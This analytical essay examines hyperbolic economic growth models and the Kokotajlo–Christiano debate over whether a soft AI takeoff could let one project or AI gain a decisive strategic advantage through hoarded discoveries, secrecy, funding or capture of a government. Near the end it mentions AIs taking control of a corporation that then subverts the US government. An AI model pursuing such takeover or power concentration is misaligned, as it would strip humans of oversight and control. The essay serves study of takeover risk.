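In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested the link between population size and population growth using estimates that went back a million years. Roodman studied output instead, which he thought was a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, and started in 10,000 BC. He added random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change all later output, and then simulated 10,000 histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Starting from 2019 output, he estimated that the median path would reach infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years.

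The fit is worse for the period that matters most. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions from earlier data, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to such predictions. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century had broken with the past, and that recent growth had been slower and steadier than his model predicted. With *B* = 0.55, a smooth curve that diverges in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, while actual growth over the previous two decades averaged less than 4 per cent.

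Other extrapolations have already failed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that output has historically followed a curve with *B* between 0.5 and 0.75. With *B* in that range, extrapolating from data for 1300 to 1950 puts the divergence in the late twentieth century. A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out that the economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6 per cent to 3.5 per cent, which seemed to have no precedent. The reader thought the fastest growth might already be in the past.

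In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubted that long-run growth had ever followed a hyperbolic curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological data, including counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, were at least weakly in tension with the hypothesis. He agreed that growth had sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thought this could equally well have been a one-off transition. He also argued that Kremer had overstated how much of early growth came from innovation.

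Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the main alternative to steady acceleration, which is three separate growth phases much like those in Hanson's 2008 argument. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very unreliable. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration over those centuries. But he thought that three separate exponentials had too many adjustable numbers to be the simpler theory and fit the data since 1500 terribly. Garfinkel considered only the data since 1500 reliable, and growth had clearly kept accelerating over that period.

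Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, when any *B* above 0 is enough for the curve to diverge. He accepted that growth might have accelerated in episodes, as his own results suggested, but he did not think this made an explosion less likely. In 2000, Hanson extrapolated from the earlier jumps and found that the next phase might double output every few days or weeks.

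For Christiano, this would be a worse result than a smooth hyperbola. An economy that went straight from doubling every 20 years to doubling every few weeks would have a fast takeoff. He suggested in the same discussion that such a jump could come from a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest until it dominates the total. If an automated sector doubled every one or two years, it would add about 5 percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. He thought this increase was gradual enough to avoid a fast takeoff.

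That is right for the speeds he chose, but not for much higher ones. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 and the automated sector quadruples every year. When the sector reaches 50, total output is 150, and a year later it is 300. This is the first time output doubles within a year, and it had grown by only about half in the previous four years. The threshold for this pattern is a rough tripling of the sector each year. Smooth growth inside the AI industry can therefore still produce a fast takeoff in the world economy.

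Garfinkel's objections make the growth curve before 1500 weak evidence. The acceleration since then is much better established, and it shows that growth rates can rise for centuries. But the slowdown since the 1960s shows that a larger economy does not automatically grow faster, so the case for future hyperbolic growth depends mainly on whether AI can do the work of the extra researchers that population growth no longer supplies.

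### Limits on the curve

No real economy can become infinite. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation stops being accurate somewhere before that point, because something it leaves out has become important. For example, the equation assumes that new ideas spread around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. In his economy of one, four and 36 units, each step takes a generation, so output becomes very large but never infinite.

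Roodman also added natural resources to his model, as a stock that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. The simulated economy still took off, a thousand years earlier than in the version without this stock, but then it consumed its resources and collapsed. He hoped this was unrealistic, since people can change their behaviour or switch to cleaner energy, but the simulation shows that growth can accelerate for a long time without continuing for ever.

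A limit prevents the growth Christiano described only if it takes effect early. Between the start of the four-year doubling and the end of the first one-year doubling, output grows eightfold if *B* = 1 and about 25-fold if *B* = 0.55. So a shortage of energy, chips or factories that held output to five times its starting level would slow growth before the first one-year doubling was over, while a ceiling at a thousand times the starting level would slow it only after the period he was concerned with.

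Many economists expect the first serious limit to come from work that AI cannot yet do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, modelled production as a large number of tasks, some of which are weak links that hold back the rest. They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving more and more tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

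Weak links limit how much AI can speed up a job, even if it does its share of the work instantly. If a job consists of ten equally long steps, making nine of them instantaneous speeds it up tenfold, while making five instantaneous only doubles its speed. By the same arithmetic, an eightfold rise in output would require machines to take over seven-eighths of the work, and a 25-fold rise would require 96 per cent, unless people became faster at the rest.

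Weak links have a very large effect on Jones and Tonetti's forecasts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that in these forecasts output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In this model, weak links delay hyperbolic growth but don't rule it out. The length of the delay depends on how soon AI can do the remaining tasks, so a forecast that assumes slow automation will also predict slow growth. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

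Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers sooner. Nearly every link has to improve before the economy speeds up, but damage to one may be enough to cause great harm. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A leading project might likewise be able to seriously damage its rivals while world output was still growing at an ordinary rate.

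## The 2019 argument that a soft takeoff can produce one dominant project

In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, heard Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo called this a soft takeoff and accepted it for the sake of argument, but disputed that it would prevent any single project from dominating. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to take over the world in such a future. He made the case in a post written in a hurry at a summer research programme, and described it as an argument by analogy that was at best one among many.

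Christiano's slogan fits fairly well with his doubling criterion. World output took about 40 years to double in the period ending in 1900. Growth ten times as fast would double it in four years, and a hundred times as fast in about five months.

Kokotajlo set out a tidier version of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. With some steps merged, it goes as follows:

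1. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a state 30 years ahead of all its competitors in technology would have had a decisive strategic advantage.
2. When progress speeds up, the necessary lead shrinks in proportion. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (about four months) is enough.
3. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common in technology, so one AI project may well have such a lead when the takeoff begins.
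4. That project has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years, because it can hoard its own discoveries while using the ones that others publish.
5. So there is a reasonable chance that a soft takeoff will give one project a decisive strategic advantage.

By 2021 he thought his case for the fourth step contained a serious mistake. The 30 per cent was an overall judgement, and he did not give a probability for each step. For comparison, four independent steps that each had a 75 per cent chance of being true would have about a 32 per cent chance of all being true.

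### Would a 30-year lead have been enough?

The first premise is about wars that never happened. To make it more definite, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. The difference in points between two players, *d*, gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player who is 400 points ahead should win about 90 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and that Poland was at least 400 points stronger than Luxembourg. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would give them roughly a 15 per cent chance of winning the war. He thought that if all of 1939 Germany had travelled back to 1910, it would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world at that time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years,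 the strongest state was at least that much stronger than the whole world had been 30 years earlier.

Most of his evidence is about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later, and the British battleship *Dreadnought* did the same to its predecessors in 1906. By "obsolete" he meant that one ship of the new type could defeat all the old ones together. He thought that in a fight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit the newer side. He also pointed to colonialism, arguing that any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted.

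The premise is more convincing for some periods than for others. HMS *Victory* was 40 years old when it served as Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar in 1805, so a 30-year lead in warship design would not have been worth much. Kokotajlo claimed only that a 30-year lead would have been decisive on several occasions, and his best cases come from the century after 1850. Nuclear weapons make the premise doubtful for recent decades. The United States of 2019 could hardly have conquered the world of 1989, because the Soviet Union then had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. A project with the equivalent of a 30-year lead today would need a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons or to take power without a war.

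The advantage also has to come almost entirely from better technology. If output doubles every 40 years, 30 years of growth makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large.

One commenter doubted even the German example, because the German army of 1939 relied on fuel, steel and other supplies that the economy of 1910 could not have provided in sufficient quantity or quality. The commenter expected its tanks to run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or could have reorganised its economy within a year or two and then conquered the world. The commenter answered that Germany had too little fuel in reserve for the first plan. Kokotajlo, calling himself "just an armchair general", accepted that this might be right.

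This objection weakens the thought experiment more than the forecast. A leading AI project would be three years ahead of the rest of the economy while still being part of it, so it could keep buying chips and electricity. But it would also depend on suppliers who could refuse to sell.

The same commenter pointed out that when the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The invasion was still a political defeat for the United States. Kokotajlo agreed, but was not sure what lesson to draw for AI. The example suggests that the first premise is about too narrow a kind of power, because world domination means governing people after defeating their armies.

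### From 30 years to a few months

Kokotajlo thought that a 30-year lead was probably not enough for a decisive strategic advantage during much of human history, but probably was after the Industrial Revolution, when progress was much faster. He conjectured that the necessary lead shrinks proportionally as progress speeds up.

Comparing two periods can show that the lead a project needs has shrunk, but not that it shrinks in proportion to the speedup in research. The lead would shrink that much only if everything between a discovery and its use sped up as much as research. Suppose research becomes a hundred times as fast, but building a large force of military drones still takes a year. A project with a four-month lead would have designs that were 30 years ahead at the old pace of research, but its rivals would have the same designs eight months before its drones were ready.

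Another commenter raised a similar problem about companies. An aircraft manufacturer that travelled 30 years into the past would lose access to the materials and parts it bought from others. Likewise, an AI company might have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in software but use the same chips as everyone else. The commenter did not think the problem was very serious, because hardware progress seemed to be slowing while software progress seemed to be speeding up, and because AI has more uses than most technologies.

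Bostrom's six races between the United States and the Soviet Union give some support to the third premise. In three of them, the leader was at least three years ahead, which is enough if progress is 10 times as fast. The lead was at least 0.3 years in every race except human spaceflight, where it was one month, and 0.3 years is enough if progress is 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo also asked readers for examples of companies or research projects that were about three years ahead of their nearest competitors. One suggested Google's search engine, which DuckDuckGo had not matched after more than a decade of trying. Another suggested Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which invented Ethernet and the desktop interface in the 1970s and early 1980s. Xerox had spent a fair amount to give each researcher a computer, but once manufacturers mass-produced personal computers, its equipment was no better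 than what anyone could buy. A third reader warned that it is often hard to tell a project that is far ahead from one doing something nobody else wants to do. NASA, for example, may be 50 years ahead at landing people on the Moon.

These examples show that leads of several years exist, but readers chose them because the leads were long, so they are weak evidence of how common such leads are. AI also has many rich competitors that want to catch up.

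### The toy model

People sometimes told Kokotajlo that a project could overpower the rest of the world only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He used a simple model to show why a project could stay ahead without doing so. In this model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish each one or keep it private. It can use its own private discoveries and all published ones.

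Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a year, its closest rival makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. Everyone else together makes 1,000 a year and publishes them all. After five years, the leader can use 5,060 discoveries, its rival 5,050 and everyone else 5,000. The leader has made little more than 1 per cent of the world's discoveries, but it can use more of them than any other project. Its lead over its rival grows by two discoveries a year.

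Kokotajlo added that the number of discoveries a project can use should affect how quickly it makes new ones. This is the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. In his model, every project would speed up, but the leader would speed up the most, so the gap would grow faster.

The model is a good answer to the claim that a leader must out-innovate everyone else combined, but it only shows who is ahead. In the example, the leader has about 1 per cent more discoveries than people who keep nothing secret. Its 60 private discoveries may be enough for it to dominate if they turn a useful AI into a superintelligence, but it is hard to see why they would be if they are ordinary improvements. The example also assumes that nobody else finds the same things independently, which is unlikely when others make 1,000 discoveries a year in the same field.

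### Secrecy and money

Hoarding fails if the secrets get out. Kokotajlo expected progress to become 10 to 100 times as fast in a soft takeoff, but he thought leaks and successful spying would be only a little more common than they are now, because the same sorts of people would work in companies and governments and use more or less the same internet. AI might make spying easier or harder. He said he was not particularly confident about this and wanted someone to study it in depth.

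If he was right, it would be much easier to keep secrets for long enough. Suppose a project has a serious leak once every ten years on average, at random times. Its chance of avoiding one is about 5 per cent over 30 years, 74 per cent over 3 years and 97 per cent over 0.3 years. But if progress and leaks both sped up tenfold, the chance of avoiding a leak for 3 years would fall back to 5 per cent.

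He gave the same explanation for why no country dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution. He recalled that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past the customs officers. England had to keep secrets across an entire economy for decades, while an AI company would have to protect one organisation for a few years.

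He gave the Manhattan Project as an example of a lead that survived spying. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project but still took about four years longer to make a bomb. The example may overstate how well an AI project's lead would survive spying. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors as well as learn the design, whereas someone who steals a finished AI system and already has enough chips can start using it at once.

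One commenter thought that a follower who stole the leader's source code might need more than 3 years, and certainly more than 0.3 years, to learn to use it as skilfully as the leader. Another expected this learning to speed up along with everything else, since AI could do much of the testing and tuning. A third thought the deciding factor was the infrastructure for using a new technology. In the age of battleships, every country that could build the new *Dreadnought* type switched to it, and the arms race started over. Germany launched its first in 1908, two years after Britain.

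Kokotajlo later seemed less optimistic about secrecy. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China were constantly hacking each other, and that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the model weights of a leading American AI company. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the system without knowing how its developers made it. The risk of theft weakens his 2019 argument, because a single theft could erase most of a lead that took years to build.

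A hoarding project also has to pay its researchers. Even if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, Kokotajlo did not expect the pressure to make money quickly to grow by the same factor. His example was DeepMind, which in 2019 had never made a profit and, by his account, was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought the leading project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

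His 2021 review lists other things that could help a leader stay ahead. A large company can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. People are more willing to work for or invest in a project they know is leading. A project with more users may also collect more data and improve its products faster. But these advantages are hard to combine with complete secrecy, because a project that hides its progress cannot easily advertise its lead, and one that sells nothing has no customers to learn from.

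### The companies that "go quiet"

Kokotajlo combined these claims in a short scenario. Early in the takeoff, the leading AI companies "go quiet". Several of them receive huge investments, or governments take them over and give them practically unlimited funding. They continue to use public research but stop sharing their own. Every project's rate of innovation rises, and the leader's rises fastest. The leader begins a year ahead of the second-best project, a lead he thought was normal for technology projects. Spying, sales and leaks may reduce this to six months by the middle of the takeoff. But he wrote that six months at that point is like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. He thought it was reasonably likely, though perhaps still not probable, that the leader could take over the world.

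His figures don't match his starting assumption. Six months would be worth 15 to 150 years only if progress were 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At the assumed 10 to 100 times, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. The scenario needs it to be worth 30 years, so progress must be at least 60 times as fast, which is in the upper part of Christiano's range or beyond it. If progress were only ten times as fast, the leader would need to extend its original one-year lead to three years instead of losing half of it.

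The scenario also assumes that rivals won't try to stop the leader. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains why they might, using an analogy with nuclear weapons. If Russia hears that America will have nuclear weapons next year, it can surrender or try some desperate plan to destroy the American programme. Similarly, governments that understood the value of a six-month lead might attack the leading AI project before it could use that lead. The leader would therefore have to hide how advanced it was, as well as how its systems worked. That may be hard if several leading companies suddenly stop publishing at about the same time.

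### Hoarding and selling

In the comments, Christiano mainly criticized the toy model for leaving out trade. Companies constantly use one another's private discoveries by paying for products that contain them. A project that wants these products needs money, so it needs something to sell. Even if everyone published every idea, the project would still have to buy chips and other equipment from the rest of the economy.

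He thought DeepMind was a misleading example for the same reason. It did not trade with the rest of the world because it had not yet made anything of much value. Once AI projects were producing valuable technology, those that sold it would progress "radically faster" than those that used it only internally. In Christiano's view, a company lets others use its technology because their payments fund further development. A project that refused to sell would fall behind its ordinary competitors.

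The difference could become large quickly. Suppose two projects start with equal budgets. One sells its technology and doubles its budget every year, while the other relies on a fixed annual grant. After three years, the first can spend eight times as much as the second.

Kokotajlo replied that investors would compare the income from selling with the expected value of a decisive strategic advantage. He thought rich investors would gladly support a company without any sales if it seemed only a few years from human-level AI. Some companies hoard technology even in very competitive industries, and militaries normally do. Christiano's argument still seems stronger for a private company in a long takeoff. Investors might pay for one or two years of secrecy, but the cost of keeping up would increase each year.

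Christiano also argued that a leader with much better technology than everyone else would not need to hoard it, because it could take over the world by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, however good the products were. Sooner or later, other people would notice the company's growing power and copy its technology, or get a government to tax or seize the company. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary commercial success leads to domination. But a government with that power could also seize a secretive project once it learned that the project existed.

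The computer engineer Wei Dai accepted part of Christiano's objection. If AI was making the economy grow 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, he expected at least 10 per cent of world output to go into AI research, perhaps mostly for hardware. In 2019, that would have been almost $9 trillion a year. Not even Google could spend that much without earning some of it back soon. Wei Dai said he was relying on intuition, not detailed analysis.

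Kokotajlo asked whether AI might accelerate AI research for a while without much effect on the rest of the economy. Deep learning had been improving for five years with little economic effect. Wei Dai thought such a period was possible if progress depended more on insights than on computing power, and if the leading projects were patient enough to forgo short-term profits. He was unsure about the first condition and thought the second was false.

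Wei Dai gave a different answer to the funding problem in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019). He thought a company that relied on investors' money was unlikely to last through a soft takeoff, but one that sold AI services and kept its methods secret could pay for its own research. He called this the "search engine" model of AGI development. Google runs its search engine this way, letting the public use it without enabling outsiders to copy it.

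Such a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage in two ways. It might get so far ahead in technology and wealth that it could defeat everyone else in an open war. Or it might sell so many AI services that its AIs did a large share of all the thinking on Earth, and then turn them all to its own purposes at once. Wei Dai suggested that the company could strengthen its monopoly by offering its AI as a chief executive and promising to coordinate fairly among all the firms that hired it. The service would become more useful to each new firm as more firms joined.

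The second route does not require a single general AI. If many separate services relied on the same basic service, whoever controlled the basic service could change how the others behaved. Several basic services might be in this position at the same time, so several companies could each have a decisive strategic advantage. Wei Dai credited this idea to a comment by a reader called ryan_b.

Kokotajlo welcomed the point about earning money without giving away secrets. After hearing from both critics, he also saw why a project without sales would struggle in a boom. Its funders one year would be "paupers" compared with those who could fund AI research the next. The project might still know more than anyone else, but its share of the funding would fall and its lead would shrink.

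Wei Dai's model improves on the original argument by removing the conflict between secrecy and income, but it makes the leader less distinctive. Christiano asked how Kokotajlo's leading project differed from all the other companies that develop technology, keep it private and charge people to use it. Kokotajlo answered that it did not. If every AI company sells services and hides its methods, the leader has far fewer public discoveries to use. It has to buy its rivals' services, and its lead depends mostly on whether it earns and invests more than they do.

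### Brains and computing power

The argument about trade rested on a disagreement about what AI progress depends on. Kokotajlo thought it depends much more than economic growth does on a few unusually clever people talking face to face. Christiano thought it came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and he expected insight to matter even less as AI became a larger part of the economy. He allowed that if a few people did drive AI progress, and that progress was overwhelmingly important to the economy, a well-organised cartel of those people could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

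Kokotajlo asked whether computing power might have the same effect. A project with more of it than the others might pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano took "more" to mean more than all the others combined. In a world that spent a large part of its income on computers, such a project would already account for a large part of all spending. He thought it would be a "coalition of states" rather than a project.

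Christiano also considered a project with more computing power than any other but only a small fraction of the world's total. He argued that this lead could be decisive only if concentrating computing power was extremely valuable, in which case investors should already have concentrated much more of it. If they had not, he wanted to know what explained such an enormous market failure. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant only that the leader would have more computing power than any other single project. In 2019 he believed DeepMind had the largest computing budget of any AI project, though it was a tiny fraction of the world's total. He was not sure whether his argument assumed a market failure.

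Investors missing such an opportunity would be less strange than Christiano suggested. They may not know in advance how much a larger project would gain, and governments may block the mergers that would create one. But given his argument, anyone who expects a small project to win through computing power has to explain why its competitors could not buy the same advantage.

### Coalitions and spies

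Kokotajlo considered whether the other projects could unite against the leader. During the Industrial Revolution, if one country had managed to keep all its technology secret, the others could have refused to share theirs. Even without an agreement, a country that won't sell its technology earns less and so innovates more slowly. He thought sharing research would be harder for AI companies than organising an embargo is for countries, because so much depended on a few people. A successful coalition would itself be a kind of project, so one project might still end up dominant.

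Christiano expected a coalition to look much like the existing world economy, with many members trading with one another. He saw no reason why a few people would control it or why it would be hard to form.

Kokotajlo answered that such a coalition could not stop the leader from using the coalition's discoveries. If thousands of companies share an idea, some will leak or sell it. Keeping it from the leader would take an almost universal embargo, and a group powerful enough to enforce one could shut the leader down instead. A weaker coalition would have to limit its secrets to a few people, such as the chief executives and boards of its member companies. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest if they united, but seldom do. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength to form.

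That prediction counts against his own conclusion, because if two or three coalitions are nearly equal in strength, none of them has a decisive strategic advantage.

Christiano asked whether Kokotajlo was assuming that the leader could spy on everyone else but nobody could spy on the leader. He did not think secrecy usually protects a company enough to make up for the trade it loses, and it seemed strange to him to expect AI to change this. Kokotajlo answered that he was assuming such an imbalance, at least if the coalition included a large part of the world. He said one company can, with difficulty, keep trade secrets from the rest of the economy, but he did not see how the rest of the economy could keep its secrets from one powerful company.

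They also disagreed about whether spying would become more or less important. Christiano thought it would matter less if it did not speed up as much as research did. Kokotajlo thought it would matter more because a successful spy could steal far more progress than before, even though spying partly depends on people working their way up through an organisation, which would take as long as ever. He may be right, but this makes the leader's position less secure, because even if thefts were no more frequent than today, each one could transfer the equivalent of decades of research.

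A later commenter suggested that growth might concentrate power. A few AI companies could increase their revenue 50-fold while a typical company only doubled its revenue. An AI company that started with 1 per cent of the economy would then have about 20 per cent. In that case, a few people might control even a coalition that looked like the world economy.

### States and companies

Kokotajlo's historical cases are about countries while his scenario is about companies, and one commenter thought this made the 30-year figure unreliable. The time a group needs to overpower the world by growing depends on its starting size. A country with an eighth of world output has to double three times, relative to everyone else, to match the whole world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year has about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income and would have to double about 17 times. The commenter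 thought explaining those extra doublings was most of the problem.

Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor measure of how close a group is to taking over. When the Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, his expedition had less than a hundred-thousandth of the country's income or population, but he ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro did much the same in Peru soon afterwards. Kokotajlo gave more detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Cortés arrived in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer an empire of several million people. He was outnumbered in every battle, but his technology helped him win, and his army grew as local groups who resented Aztec rule joined him. Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian and that the cases proved nothing about AI.

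Disease also killed a large part of the Aztec population and army during the war, and many historians now give more weight to the Spaniards' Indigenous allies than to their weapons. Some readers thought this undermined the example. After reading three books on the subject, Kokotajlo concluded that his account had held up well. The conquest shows at least that a very small group can take over a large society by using its internal divisions, but it is much weaker evidence that a technological lead was enough.

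The commenter who raised the question of size also found domination by a large country less interesting, because the special worry about AI was that something tiny might take over the world. Another reader did not see why the worry had to be special, and thought it would be important enough if AI allowed the United States to do what Britain did in the nineteenth century.

A government can also avoid the funding problem. Kokotajlo described one that taxes an economy booming from companies' use of published AI technology and spends the money on a secret AGI project. The project can use all the public research as well as its own discoveries. It doesn't need to sell anything, and its budget grows with the boom. Suppose the country produces a quarter of world output and spends 2 per cent of that on the project. The project then receives 0.5 per cent of world output, about 500 times as much as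 a company that spends a hundred-thousandth of world output.

This version of the 2019 argument is the most convincing because it answers Christiano's point that a hoarder gradually runs out of money. But it does not show that one government would stay ahead of others with the same plan, and a project of that size would be hard to hide.

Governments also have powers that companies lack. One commenter imagined a fairly ordinary AI that was very good at choosing targets in a nuclear war and worth 1,000 Elo points to whoever used it. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a country with a large nuclear arsenal could benefit. The first of the United States, Russia and China to get it would gain a temporary decisive strategic advantage, although the commenter thought that country would be unlikely to risk a first strike.

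By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Kokotajlo agreed that a country might gain a decisive lead. Christiano thought it plausible that one of the great powers could get ahead of its rivals in technology and eventually be able to win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time if economic and technological progress accelerated. Kokotajlo had not expected him to agree, and said he too thought a decisive strategic advantage was much more likely if a national government was involved.

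Christiano and Kokotajlo still disagreed about whether a company could get so far ahead. Christiano doubted that it could while it was still a small part of the world economy. Kokotajlo answered in 2021 that he had imagined a corporation gaining control of the American government, never fighting a war against it. The corporation would use lobbying and activism aided by advanced technology, and "maybe some skullduggery". Usually, AIs that it had built or bought would already have taken control of the corporation itself.

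## The 2021 correction on how leads shrink when progress speeds up

A project's lead over its rivals can be measured in discoveries or in time. In his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo treated these as the same quantity. While writing the improved version of the post he had promised readers, he realised that a lead made up of private discoveries gets shorter in time when everyone speeds up. He explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Many commenters had attacked the step about keeping a lead for several years, but as far as he could tell, none of them had noticed this mistake.

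### Ideas and years

The ideas lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to get as many discoveries as the leader has now. The follower's speed connects the two:

clock-time lead = ideas lead / ideas the follower gains per year

Suppose the world adds 100 ideas a year and the follower can use nearly all of them. A leader with 100 private ideas is then one year ahead. If research speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and can close the same gap in about five weeks. The leader would now need 1,000 private ideas to be a year ahead, even though it has not leaked anything or slowed down.

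In 2019, Kokotajlo applied the speedup only to the lead a project needs, which fell from 30 years to three. But a 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year and a three-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year both amount to 3,000 ideas. The project still needs the same number of private discoveries, so acceleration alone doesn't make dominance easier to achieve.

A project that was three years ahead at the old pace has 300 of those 3,000 ideas. To stay three years ahead at the new pace, it has to find another 2,700 ideas that nobody else has. The 2019 argument made this look like simply keeping the same lead. By 2021, Kokotajlo thought that if a project makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

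His toy model from 2019 has the same problem. Suppose the leader makes 12 private discoveries a year, its closest rival makes 10, and everyone else publishes 1,000. After five years the leader is 10 discoveries ahead, but the rival gains 1,010 a year, including the published ones, so it needs less than four days to reach the total the leader has now.

### Two cars and a strong wind

Kokotajlo compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to two identical cars on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If each car speeds up by 3 metres per second every second, the first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off, and 90 metres ahead once both have reached 30 metres per second. The distance has grown, but the first car is still three seconds ahead. In the same way, the leading project's lead in ideas grows while its lead in clock time stays fixed.

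He then supposed that the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. In the car analogy, public research is a strong wind that supplies 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration. It pushes both cars equally and at the same moment, wherever they are on the ramp. The first car's lead grows slightly in distance but becomes much shorter in time.

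His model lets us calculate how much the lead changes. Each project finds new ideas at a rate that depends on how many it can already use. Suppose both projects make a share *s* of their own progress and get the rest from public research. If the overall pace rises by a factor of *M*, and the gap is small compared with everything the projects know, the ideas lead is multiplied by *M*^*s* and the clock-time lead by *M*^(*s* − 1). The table shows what happens to a one-year lead of 100 ideas when progress becomes ten times as fast.

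| Share of progress made in-house | Ideas lead afterwards | Clock-time lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 12 months |
| 50% | 316 | 3.8 months |
| 30% | 200 | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 126 | 1.5 months |
| 0% | 100 | 1.2 months |

Even when half of all progress is private and the rest is shared, the leader's lead, measured in time, shrinks by more than two-thirds.

### Two rivals that share nothing

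The top row of the table is the best case for a leader. It looks better still in terms of output if growth is hyperbolic. Take two economies on the same curve, with growth rates that rise in proportion to their output (*B* = 1 in the growth equation), and suppose that neither learns anything from the other. The follower is *τ* years behind. If the leader's curve has *T* years left before it diverges, the follower's has *T* + *τ*. Output on this curve is inversely proportional to the time left, so

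leader's output / follower's output = (*T* + *τ*) / *T*

For a lead of six months, *τ* = 0.5.

| Years left on the leader's curve (*T*) | Time until the leader's output doubles | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 years | 1.06 times |
| 1 | 6 months | 1.5 times |
| 0.1 | 18 days | 6 times |

The leader's economy goes from 6 per cent larger than the other to six times as large, though its lead never exceeds six months. If both economies had kept doubling every four years, the leader's would have stayed about 9 per cent larger. With Roodman's estimate of *B*, about 0.55, the gap widens faster, and the three ratios are about 1.1, 2.1 and 26.

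The sixfold advantage comes very late, when output is doubling in 18 days and the equation may well no longer be accurate. At the fastest pace in Christiano's slogan, when output doubles in about five months, *T* is about 0.8 and the leader's output is only about 1.6 times the follower's. But 30 years of growth during the Industrial Revolution multiplied output by only about 1.7, and Kokotajlo thought the technology behind such a gap was decisive. If he was right, a six-month lead at that pace could be nearly enough to be decisive, as long as the follower learned nothing from the leader.

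*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid technological progress would bring, shows that the ratio of a leader's output to its rival's can keep growing even if output never becomes infinite. In its example, output grows as e^(*t*²), which is always finite. A group one unit of time ahead has about 20 times its rival's output at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. The numbers are only illustrative, but the ratio widens in this way for any curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

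Chemists who study self-copying molecules have found the same pattern. According to *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017), every competing species survives when growth is slower than exponential, and the best copier wins when growth is exponential. When growth is faster than exponential, a species that is already dominant can keep out one that copies itself more efficiently, which the paper calls "survival of the first".

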